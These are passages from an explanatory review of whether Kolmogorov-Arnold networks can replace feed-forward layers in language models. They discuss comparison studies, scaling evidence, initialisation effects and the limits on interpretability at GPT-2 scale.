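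In *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models*, Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026) replace the feed-forward MLP with nested fractions of weighted sums rather than a KAN. They test this in several architectures, including GPT-2 and Llama-3, and save about a third of the parameters in the models that use the whole network for every token. They write that the scalability and training cost of KANs "remain open questions", but they don't include a KAN in their comparison, so their results don't show how one would perform in the same test.

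### No advantage so far, or no way to scale?

In a note in pykan, the official KAN software, Ziming Liu wrote that people often asked him whether KANs would be the next generation of language models, and that he had no good intuition about it. He had designed KANs with small problems in mathematics and physics in mind. He added that accuracy and interpretability can mean different things for science and for language models, which makes it hard to apply the KAN paper's conclusions to language models.

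At about 14 million parameters, the KAN variants that Alves and Vicente tested most thoroughly had no consistent advantage over conventional blocks. They used ten seeds per type, so the result is fairly solid for this dataset and these tests.

How KANs perform in larger models is much less clear, because the two larger comparisons cover different KAN variants, use short training runs and have no repeated seeds. Their results count against MLPEdge and GR-KAN as trained there, but cannot show that KANs in general fail to scale. Alves and Vicente say that a credible claim about scaling would need at least 10,000 training steps at 286 million parameters for both kinds of network, several seeds, and models of intermediate size to show whether the gap is closing. No larger comparison of this kind seems to have appeared since their paper came out in July 2026.

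*Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) notes that there has been little study of how KANs improve with more data. It finds that the error of several KAN variants follows a power law as the dataset grows, with different exponents in different ranges, but it tests image classification rather than language modeling.

Poor training methods may explain some of the failures of KANs with separate B-splines. Yang and Wang's ablation showed that a KAN's accuracy depends heavily on its starting values. From Alves and Vicente's description, their B-spline networks seem to have started from conventional random values, without a correction like the one that helped so much on ImageNet. A useful next step would be to test a B-spline KAN with matched initialisation in a small language model before training a large one.

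Better training would not make such a model readable. With one curve per connection, the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small would contain about 57 million curves. Pruning a fifth or a quarter of them, as Alves and Vicente could in their small model, would still leave more than 40 million.
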